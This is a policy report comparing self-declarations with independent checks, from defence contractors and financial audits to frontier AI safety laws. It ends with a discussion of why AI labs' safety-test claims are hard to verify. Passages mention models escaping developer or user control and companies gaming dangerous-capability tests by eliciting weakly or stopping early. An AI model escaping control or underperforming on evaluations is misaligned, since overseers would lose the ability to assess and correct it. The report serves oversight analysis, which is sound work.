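In their NIST introduction, Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's declaration is the usual choice when the consequences of a faulty product are low, there are suitable penalties for selling one, "and/or" there is a suitable way to get it off the market. The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition is enough. If it is, a manufacturer could vouch for its own very dangerous product as long as the fines were large. StandardsPortal's online guide *Supplier's Declaration* gives a similar list without the "and/or":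 low risk, penalties that deter, and efficient recourse when something goes wrong. It adds that the market must demand or allow a declaration.

US practice suggests that severe harm can outweigh the other two conditions. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of children's products, for which the Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing even though it also has civil and criminal penalties and a recall system. Under the rules for radio equipment, a device with a transmitter needs a certificate from an approved private body, which must later retest samples. Many devices without a transmitter, such as ordinary computer accessories, can be sold on the maker's own declaration.

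Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, recommend that agencies designing their own scheme first decide how much confidence they need. An agency should weigh the risk and consequences of a failure against what it would cost everyone to demonstrate that the product meets the requirements. The result is a judgement, not a calculated number. To reach it, the agency should ask, among other things, whether the industry has a documented record of meeting the requirements, whether science-based methods for checking exist, whether legal liability really deters, and how likely a recall is. The answers help determine whether the supplier, the buyer or an outsider should do the checking.

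The international standard for these declarations, ISO/IEC 17050, has none of the three conditions. Its first part, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2004), applies to any sector "where it is desirable, or necessary" to attest to something, and leaves that decision to others. It deals with how to make a declaration properly, and is stricter than the Common Form in several ways:

- The declaration must rest on the results of an actual assessment, such as a test or an audit, though the supplier may carry it out.
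- A declaration for a group of similar products must hold for every one of them.
- The supplier must have procedures for re-evaluating the declaration after a significant design change, a relevant change of ownership or management, or new information that the product may no longer conform.
- Preferably, the person who reviews the results should not be the person who signs.

Tern's head of engineering did both jobs in April, which the Common Form allows. Under the ISO standard, the researcher's report in September might also have prompted a review of the declaration, but the form required nothing in response. ISO suggests in the standard's second part that people may accept a declaration more readily if the supplier keeps the supporting documents and provides them on request. M-22-18 made such requests optional.

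The software scheme met the conditions only in part. An agency could stop using a product, but that would not undo the theft of data an intruder had already copied. The consequences could be serious, as the SolarWinds breach had just shown. NIST's exception for riskier products helps only if someone assesses each product's risk.

Frontier AI meets the first condition less well, because the statements that matter most concern whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Withdrawal depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall the copies once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The remaining condition, an adequate penalty, depends on the law.

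### Defence contractors that scored themselves

American defence contractors assess themselves under a scheme similar to the software one, except that theirs produces a numerical score. Those that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, which lists 110 security requirements. Since late 2020, they have had to score themselves against it and report the result to the Defense Department. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, so the lowest possible score is -203.

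The department had reason to doubt contractors' word before it introduced the scores. In *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* (2019), its inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply protections their contracts required. The weaknesses included missing multi-factor authentication and weak passwords, which a company could easily have found for itself. Under the scoring scheme, the department can reassess a contractor itself, but it has published little about how its results compare with the contractors' own scores, so the size of the typical error is unknown.

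In the best-documented error, MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually -142, a difference of 246 points on a scale that spans 313. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* (2025) adds that the company had failed to implement 78% of the required measures.

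The company settled in March 2025 and admitted these facts, but they don't establish what its managers believed in January 2021. The managers may have known that 104 was wrong, or someone may have scored the list generously without checking carefully. There is no such uncertainty from July 2022, because the company had the lower score and left the higher one in place for another eleven months. The government learned of the problem through a whistleblower's lawsuit, and the whistleblower received $851,000 of the $4.6 million settlement. The settlement does not indicate that anyone had broken into the company's systems, so the false score may have come to light without a breach.

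One case is weak evidence about contractors in general, since prosecutors choose the worst cases. But it does show how wrong a self-reported score can be, even with detailed requirements, numerical scoring and the risk of going to court over a false claim. The Common Form had softer wording and no score, so an error of the same size would have been harder to detect.

The department judged self-attestation unreliable, and its main remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme with independent assessors. Companies can assess themselves for the first of its three levels. For the second, which covers the 110 requirements, the contract determines whether a company can assess itself or needs an accredited outside assessor. Government staff assess companies for the third. The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Wider use of outside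 assessors was due to begin with the second phase on 10 November 2026.

In July 2026 the department suspended that phase. DefenseScoop reported that government research had suggested the requirements would drive many businesses out of defence work. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), contracts may require only self-assessments during the suspension, and officials must remove demands for outside or government certification from new and existing contracts. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) describes the aim as reform rather than abolition. For now, the department is relying on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments.

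The department also asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause, and that critics of the programme stressed the burden on small firms. Many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments, so their support is unsurprising, but the cost to a small firm is real. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also wanted the programme to focus less on assessments at a single point in time. That is a fair criticism, but it applies to self-assessment too, since MORSECORP's score of 104 stayed on file for more than two years.

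By 27 October 2026 the task force reviewing the programme had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The suspension was based on cost and the supply of contractors, not on any finding that self-reported scores had become more accurate.

### Financial controls without an auditor

Company accounts allow a broader comparison. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to report each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are the routines that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give its own opinion on those controls. Many smaller companies are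 exempt from 404(b), so their investors get only the managers' statement.

In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Ge, Koester and McVay estimated what the exemption saved and what it cost between 2007 and 2014. Because no auditor had examined the exempt companies' controls, they used statistical methods to estimate how many companies had weak controls but reported effective ones, and what happened to those companies afterwards.

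They estimated that companies saved $388 million in audit fees but lost $719 million in future earnings, because companies that did not disclose weaknesses also tended not to fix them. They also estimated that share prices were slow to reflect the undisclosed problems, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. The $719 million and $935 million should not be added together, because lower earnings are one reason for share prices to fall, and a delayed fall mostly moves a loss from shareholders who sell early to those who buy from them. The lost earnings alone are almost twice the saving in fees, although that estimate depends on how well the statistical model identified the companies with hidden weaknesses.

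These companies were small, and their managers risked legal trouble if they knowingly misreported. Some probably did so anyway, but many may not have known their reports were wrong. In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), Bedard and Graham used audit firms' records to study companies that did have auditors. The auditors, not the companies, had found about three-quarters of the weaknesses that were still unfixed. Companies also often rated a weakness as less serious than their auditors did. An honest manager at a company without an auditor could therefore have signed a clean report while most of the company's remaining problems were undiscovered.

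The same could easily happen with a software form signed "to the best of my knowledge". A larger penalty would make managers more careful about what they sign and might lead them to search harder, but they would still lack an auditor's experience of where to look.

### When the audited company chooses the auditor

Outside auditors are not always reliable either. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have an environmental audit each year. Under the ordinary system, a plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor that reported high pollution readings could expect to lose the customer.

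Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which they assigned at random to a new system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
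- Separate teams went back to some plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The repeat measurements also covered plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare those auditors' reports with actual emissions. The auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the true figure was about 59%. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just under the limit.

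Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution, which suggests that some had been polluting because they expected a clean report whatever they did. The experiment is strong evidence that the old arrangement caused the misreporting, because chance decided which plants had which system. But the changes were made together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Random assignment of auditors might have achieved little if nobody had repeated their measurements.

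Gujarat's ordinary auditors were formally third parties by the definition in Carnahan and Phelps's introduction, but their particulate reports were hardly better than a plant's own declaration. The question of who hires and pays the assessor will also arise with AI audits.

### Whether signing makes people more honest

Signing may have some value of its own. An executive who has to sign a statement might read it more carefully or feel worse about lying. Mitch Herckis of OMB seemed to hope for something like this when he said that senior people would take the software form seriously.

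For some years, a well-known experimental result seemed to support an easy way to strengthen the effect. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (2012), by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Two of the experiments took place in a laboratory, and the third used a car insurer's forms, on which customers reported their mileage. Customers had a reason to understate it, because a higher figure could mean a higher premium. Those who signed at the top appeared to report about 10% more miles.

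*Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies, by the original researchers and others, that found no such effect. The team also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different mileages before the original experiment began, which should not happen if chance decides who gets which form.

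In 2021 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty* on their blog, Data Colada, based on work with a group of anonymous researchers. The insurance data contained about as many customers who had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none who had driven more than 50,000, a pattern real drivers would not produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

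The retraction removes the evidence about where to put the signature, but a much larger experiment suggests that a promise of honesty can itself reduce cheating. In *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (Zickfeld et al., 2025), 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game in which they reported income and paid tax on it. Some made no promise, and the rest first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect.

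So the wording of a promise matters, and a well-written one may make some people more honest. But a company's attestation is very different from the players' promises. The players knew their own income, acted alone and had small sums at stake, whereas a chief executive who signs a software form relies on colleagues' reports and may have a large contract to lose. An oath might make that executive less willing to lie, but the executive still can't disclose a weakness that nobody has reported.

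### How far a signature should change a buyer's mind

A buyer who receives a signed form should ask how much more likely a company is to sign if it follows the practices than if it doesn't. With Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the buyer can use that comparison to calculate how much the form should change their confidence that the company follows the practices. The figures below are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones for software or AI.

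Suppose a government agency buys from 1,000 companies and believes, before seeing any forms, that 600 of them comply with the requirements. Of those 600, 95% sign, which makes 570. The other 5% are too cautious or too disorganised. Of the 400 that don't comply, 70% sign anyway, which makes 280. Some are lying, some haven't looked, and some have interpreted the qualifiers generously. The agency now has 850 signed forms, of which 570 are true:

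$$P(\text{complies} \mid \text{signed}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.95}{0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.57}{0.85} \approx 67\%$$

The signature has raised the agency's confidence from 60% to 67%. About a third of the companies that signed do not comply.

Now suppose that the agency uses a check instead. Compliant companies still get through 95% of the time, but only 20% of the non-compliant ones do. That gives 570 true passes and 80 false ones, so the agency can be about 88% confident in a company that passes. Only one number has changed, the share of non-compliant companies that get through:

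| Non-compliant companies that get through | Confidence in a company that gets through |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 70% (the signature) | 67% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 20% (the check) | 88% |
| 5% | 97% |

In the top row, compliant and non-compliant companies are equally likely to get through, so the agency learns nothing about whether a company complies. A penalty that deterred more non-compliant companies from signing would move a signature down the table, even without routine checks. A weak audit would sit near the top. In Gujarat, about 41% of plants under the ordinary system met the particulate limit, but auditors passed about 93%. Even if every plant they failed was over the limit, a pass would have raised a reader's confidence that a plant complied from 41% to only 44%.

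The agency's starting belief also matters. If 900 of the 1,000 companies complied, the same signature would raise the agency's confidence only from 90% to about 92%. This is why an industry's track record is on Carnahan and Phelps's list of questions. A buyer may reasonably accept declarations in a trade where nearly everyone is known to comply and a failure does little harm, even though the declarations add almost no evidence.

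The agency can learn more from a missing signature than from a signature. In the first example, 150 companies do not sign, and 120 of them (80%) do not comply. If a company declines to sign, the agency's confidence that it complies should therefore fall from 60% to 20%, a much larger change than the seven-point rise from a signature. But this works only if companies are free to decline and the agency notices when they do. If every company has to sign to stay in business, more of the non-compliant ones will sign, and both the signature and its absence become less useful.

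## What frontier developers declare about their safety testing

The Common Form gave every software supplier the same short list of practices to attest to. Frontier AI laws mostly let each developer write and publish its own list, then report on how it followed that list. Three US states have passed such laws, the European Union has a similar code, and a bill in Congress would create a national version. Large developers therefore have to disclose something about their safety tests, but they still choose most of the content.

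### The three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

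The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice would not qualify, so a developer does not have to report tests for that.

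A large developer has to produce three documents:

- **A frontier AI framework**, which it publishes on its website and reviews at least once a year. It describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights.
- **A transparency report**, which it publishes before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified model. It summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report.
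- **A summary of any assessment of risks from internal use**, which it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

The internal-use summaries matter because a model could escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company has used it. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

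*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets out these duties but does not name any test that a developer must run. The transparency report covers the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for, so a framework that calls for little testing can lead to a report with little in it. The developer must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it seems to be allowed to say that they weren't involved at all. It can also publish the report on the day it releases the model, which gives outsiders no time to read it beforehand. A developer below the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and does not have to report anything about its tests.

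There is a reasonable case for leaving so much to developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Tests that a legislature chose two years ago would probably be too easy for today's models. But two developers can promise very different things and both comply with SB 53.

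*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and co-authors (2026), describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. The law's declaration duties rely more on trust than on verification. They let a developer choose its own thresholds and summarise its own results, and they do not require it to send the state its test records. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be.

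New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S. 8828, repeats much of SB 53 word for word. Unlike SB 53, it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten subjects. This sounds stricter, but the act sets no standard for how much detail is enough.

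A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, and may consider requiring further reports or publications. It could therefore ask developers for more uniform statements without a new law. Every two years, large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and three contacts. The first contact answers the government's questions but does not vouch for the company's tests.

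Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an annual independent audit start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The enrolled text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so they seem to be due from January 2027, a year before the frameworks they are supposed to follow. This may not matter much, because large developers already need a framework under California's law.

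Illinois also requires the summaries in developers' transparency reports to be machine-readable. This would make it easier to compare companies if they reported the same items.

The definitions, the ten subjects and the contents of the transparency report are almost the same in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the state laws amount to a de facto national standard, which describes the declarations better than Levi and colleagues' term, an emerging patchwork. The laws differ mostly in supervision and deadlines. For example, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

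### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or security. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way for companies to show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them started a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

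Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework and gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. In the report, the company describes how it intends the model to behave, how it tested the model and what safeguards it has in place. It must also justify its conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable and explain the safety margins it allowed.

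That last requirement goes further than the state laws. A developer in California must report what it did and found, but it does not have to argue that the model is safe enough. A signatory in Europe must make that argument, though it largely sets its own criteria for "acceptable". The chapter also requires testers' elicitation to be at least state of the art and to account for what people who might misuse the model could realistically achieve.

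The AI Office receives the model report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary, and the company can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. A European regulator can therefore see much more than a Californian one, though the public may see less than it would in California. The duties apply only if the company offers the model in the EU, so they cover internal use only in part. For models that are offered there, the risk assessment runs through the model's whole life, including the period before release.

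### The federal bill and the testing agreements

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that it came from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there on 9 September.

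The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts the states' frameworks and transparency reports but measures a company's size differently. The bill defines a large developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. That would cover a lab with a large training budget but modest sales, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold would miss.

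The bill would also give developers less say over what goes into their frameworks, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements within 180 days of the bill becoming law. If a company redacted a published report, it would have to send that official the full version, whereas the state laws only require the company to keep it for five years.

For "very large" developers, the bill adds a standard for results. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers, would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The IVO would make and sign that judgement, so the developer would still not have to declare its model safe.

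If it passes, the bill could make the state laws largely irrelevant, because it would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Lawyers might dispute whether a duty that a state has already enacted counts as new.

The federal government also tests some models by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST announced that the agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release, but it did not publish the text with the announcement. Government staff run their own tests under these agreements, which do not require a safety declaration from the company. The tests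 can produce better evidence than a signed declaration would, but companies are free not to take part, and the public has no right to the results.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Does a company officer sign? | What the company claims | Internal use | What it can redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | It followed its own framework, with test results | Yes, in confidential summaries | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything the law requires |
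| RAISE (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | As in California | Yes, as in California | As in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | No, only the lead auditor does | As in California | Yes, as in California | As in California |
| EU Code | Voluntary; underlying duties enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Not each report | It followed a process, and the remaining risk is acceptable | Partly | Very little from the regulator; much more from the public |
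| FRONTIER Act | Bill, pending in committee on 9 September 2026 | No, auditors and IVOs do | It followed its framework, with test results | Yes | As in the states, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms"; the regulator gets the full version |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary, since August 2024 | Not a safety claim | Nothing; the government runs tests | Unclear | Unclear |

The Common Form requires a named officer to sign a statement about software development practices, but none of these schemes requires one to sign a statement about the tests. A company is still responsible for a false statement that no officer signed, but having to sign might prompt extra care.

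### Secure development guidance for AI models

NIST has extended the SSDF to AI. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, appeared in July 2024 as Special Publication 800-218A. President Biden had asked for it in his 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the guidance is still available for voluntary use.

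NIST SP 800-218A keeps the structure of the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and adds recommendations for people who build AI models. It recommends that developers protect training data and model weights from unauthorized copying or changes. Before using data, they should check it for poisoning, meaning examples planted to make the model misbehave. They should also record where the data came from, as far as they know, and include the model in their security tests. Those tests can include red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

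A lab could attest to many of these practices much as a software company attests to those in the Common Form. The guidance covers how a company builds and evaluates a model, but not how anyone deploys or operates it. More importantly, it is about security, which here means helping a developer make sure that its model is the one it meant to build and that attackers can't easily steal or tamper with it.

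The SolarWinds attack was that kind of problem, because customers received code that the company had never meant to ship. But an AI model can be dangerous even when nothing has gone wrong at the lab. Suppose a company trains a model on carefully checked data in a well-guarded data centre, nobody tampers with it, and it turns out to be very good at explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. The danger comes from an ability that the company may have created on purpose, since the same knowledge is useful to medical researchers.

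A thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so protecting the weights also protects the public. Red teaming might show that users can get around the model's refusals. But the guidance does not say which dangerous abilities a developer should measure or what score would be too high. A lab could follow all of the guidance without testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

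### The Common Form, rewritten for a lab

Calder, a fictional lab, is about to release a model called Calder 3. The form below keeps the software form's opening words, "to the best of my knowledge", and lists six things for the signer to declare.

| Line | What the signer declares | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model security | Calder keeps the systems that train and store its models separate from its other networks. It requires multi-factor authentication for every account that can reach the weights, and it logs access. | Almost unchanged, from clauses 1(a) to 1(c) |
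| 2. Tests run | Before release, Calder tested this model for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities and for attempts to escape human control. A dated list is attached. | In part; nobody has agreed which tests belong on the list |
| 3. Elicitation | Calder's testers made an adequate effort to bring out the most the model could do. | No agreed standard |
| 4. Thresholds | Calder decided before testing which results would require stronger safeguards or stop the release, and it acted on them. | No agreed standard for where to set them |
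| 5. Safeguards | Calder had people try to defeat the model's safeguards, and the safeguards were strong enough for release. | No agreed standard for "strong enough" |
| 6. Incident response | Calder monitors for serious incidents, accepts reports from outsiders, and notifies the authorities within 72 hours. | Almost unchanged, from clauses 1(f) and 4(c), with a firmer deadline |

Line 1 requires little change to the software form beyond adding the word "weights". Line 6 is stricter than the Common Form, which never required a supplier to report a break-in. Calder would need to choose its definition of an incident carefully. Under the three state laws, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so its definition would be the better one to copy, because a lab should report the theft of its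 most dangerous model without waiting for someone to get hurt.

Line 2 looks like clause 4(a), which has software companies scan their code before each release. Tests, like scans, leave dated records. But the state laws name only broad kinds of harm, so a lab could sign line 2 whether it covered biology with 20 multiple-choice questions or with a months-long study of whether the model helps novices in a laboratory.

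The problem is worse for line 3. Suppose Calder gives its model 40 hacking tasks, and the model has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt. With one attempt per task, it would solve about 4. If testers allow ten attempts, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of solving a given task at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The model would then solve about 26 of the 40 tasks. If Calder's threshold is 20, the first result is well below it and the second is above it, although the model has not changed. Real hackers can usually try more than once, so ten attempts seems more realistic, but there is no agreed number. The EU Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which is a start, but a signer still has to work out what the state of the art is.

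In line 4, Calder can honestly declare that it wrote down a threshold of 20 tasks in March and tested the model in April, but not that 20 is the right number, because developers and governments have not agreed on one. The minimum requirements in the federal bill might narrow the choice of threshold, if Congress passes the bill and the Under Secretary makes the requirements specific.

Line 5 has the same difficulty. Calder can say that 30 people spent two weeks attacking its safeguards and found four ways through, all of which Calder then blocked. Whether that is enough depends on how many people will attack the model after release and how much harm one successful attack could do.

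The lines also cover different periods. Lines 1 and 6 describe how Calder usually works, so one signature could cover all its models until something changes, as the Common Form allows. Lines 2 to 5 describe a single model. A low score for Calder 3 is weak evidence about Calder 4, which will probably be more capable, so the company would need to sign again for each release and after any substantial modification. The state laws let the developer explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial, while the federal bill would have the Under Secretary set the criteria.

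CISA handled hard-to-define practices by adding phrases such as "good-faith effort" to the software form. If Calder did the same, its head of testing could honestly sign lines 3 to 5 after one attempt per task. Replacing the judgements with facts would be more useful. Line 3 could say that testers made ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, gave the model a web browser and a command line, and used a version trained not to refuse. That statement is either true or false, even though nobody has agreed that ten attempts are enough, and readers who think ten is too few can say so.

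## Why claims about safety tests are harder to check

Suppose that the fictional lab Calder runs its 40 hacking tasks in April and Calder 3 solves 15, five short of the threshold. Calder releases the model in May and states: "We tested this model before release and its risk was below our threshold." Nobody at Calder has lied, but the statement is a good guide to the model's danger only if five things are true:

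1. The version that Calder tested is the version it released.
2. The testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model could do.
3. The model behaved in the tests as it does in use.
4. Calder read the result fairly against its threshold.
5. The safeguards that Calder tested are the ones now in operation.

The conclusion can fail if any of these five links fails. A reader who was 90% sure of each link would be only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ sure of all five if they were independent. These figures are made up, and a lab that is careful about one link is probably careful about the others, which would raise the 59% somewhat. The nearest software claim, that a company scans its code before each release, can go wrong in fewer ways.

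### Whether the tested model is the released one

Developers often keep training and adjusting a model after testing starts. They may also change its system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message), its tools, or how long it can reason. An outsider would therefore need an exact identifier for both the tested model and the one customers use, such as a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anything in the file does). The outsider would also need a list of later changes to the system prompt and tools. Companies usually publish a model's name and some scores, but one name can cover several versions.

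For software, this problem is mostly solved. A build log shows which code went into which release, and a customer who has the program can calculate its hash and compare it with the supplier's. Comparing hashes would not have exposed the Orion back door, because SolarWinds' own build system had put it into the official file. People who use an AI model over the internet never receive a file to compare. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for better system cards, says AI lacks something like software's changelogs and bills of materials. It calls for "living" cards that record updates and repaired hazards from one release to the next.

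A dispute over Google's Gemini 3 concerned this link. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

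That is an inference from timing, and Google may have been right about which model it was. But a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance, even if the weights are identical. The further tests may also have been thorough, but during that week the public's only evidence of them was the spokesperson's statement.

Outside testers face the same difficulty when they work before a release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a snapshot is the only way to find problems before customers get the model. But the results apply to the released model only to the extent that the developer's later changes were small, and the developer, not the tester, knows what those changes were.

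### Whether the testers tried hard enough

To tell whether Calder 3's score of 15 reflects a weak model or weak elicitation, an outsider would need to know the number of attempts per task, the time and computing budget, the prompts, the tools, and whether the testers used a version trained not to refuse. The transcripts would be the most useful records because they show everything the model did. An assessor might find, for example, that Calder 3 failed eight tasks because its command line kept crashing. Without those crashes, it might have solved 23 tasks and crossed the threshold.

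According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies rarely publish the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to judge whether its conclusions generalize. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, so that third parties can assess the tests from a model report. Earlier checklists asked for some of the same things, such as prompts, computing budgets, comparison scores and an analysis plan fixed in advance, but none covered the whole evaluation in a form that was easy to apply to a model card.

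*STREAM (ChemBio)* also points to a known problem with general performance tests, where some companies have tried several variants of a model and tuned them to a particular benchmark. Companies want high scores on those tests for marketing, but they want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, so the equivalent trick would be to stop trying early. *STREAM (ChemBio)* raises this only as a future possibility. Such a trick would be hard to spot, because a half-hearted test and a weak model can produce the same score.

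Better reporting would make safety claims easier to check, but it wouldn't be enough. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that gathers published test results and scores how completely each one is reported. It warns that a high completeness score does not indicate how thorough the test was. Calder could make only one attempt per task and still report the test completely, but readers would then know how few attempts it had made.

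A software scan also depends on the tool, and a crude scanner misses flaws. But someone with the same code and scanner can repeat the scan and should get much the same list. Researchers also keep looking for flaws after a release, and over the years their public reports show how much the supplier's own checks missed. Later findings can also correct a model's test score. If a user with better tools gets Calder 3 to solve 30 of the tasks, that shows April's score was too low. But by then the model is in use, and a criminal who finds the same method has no reason to report it.

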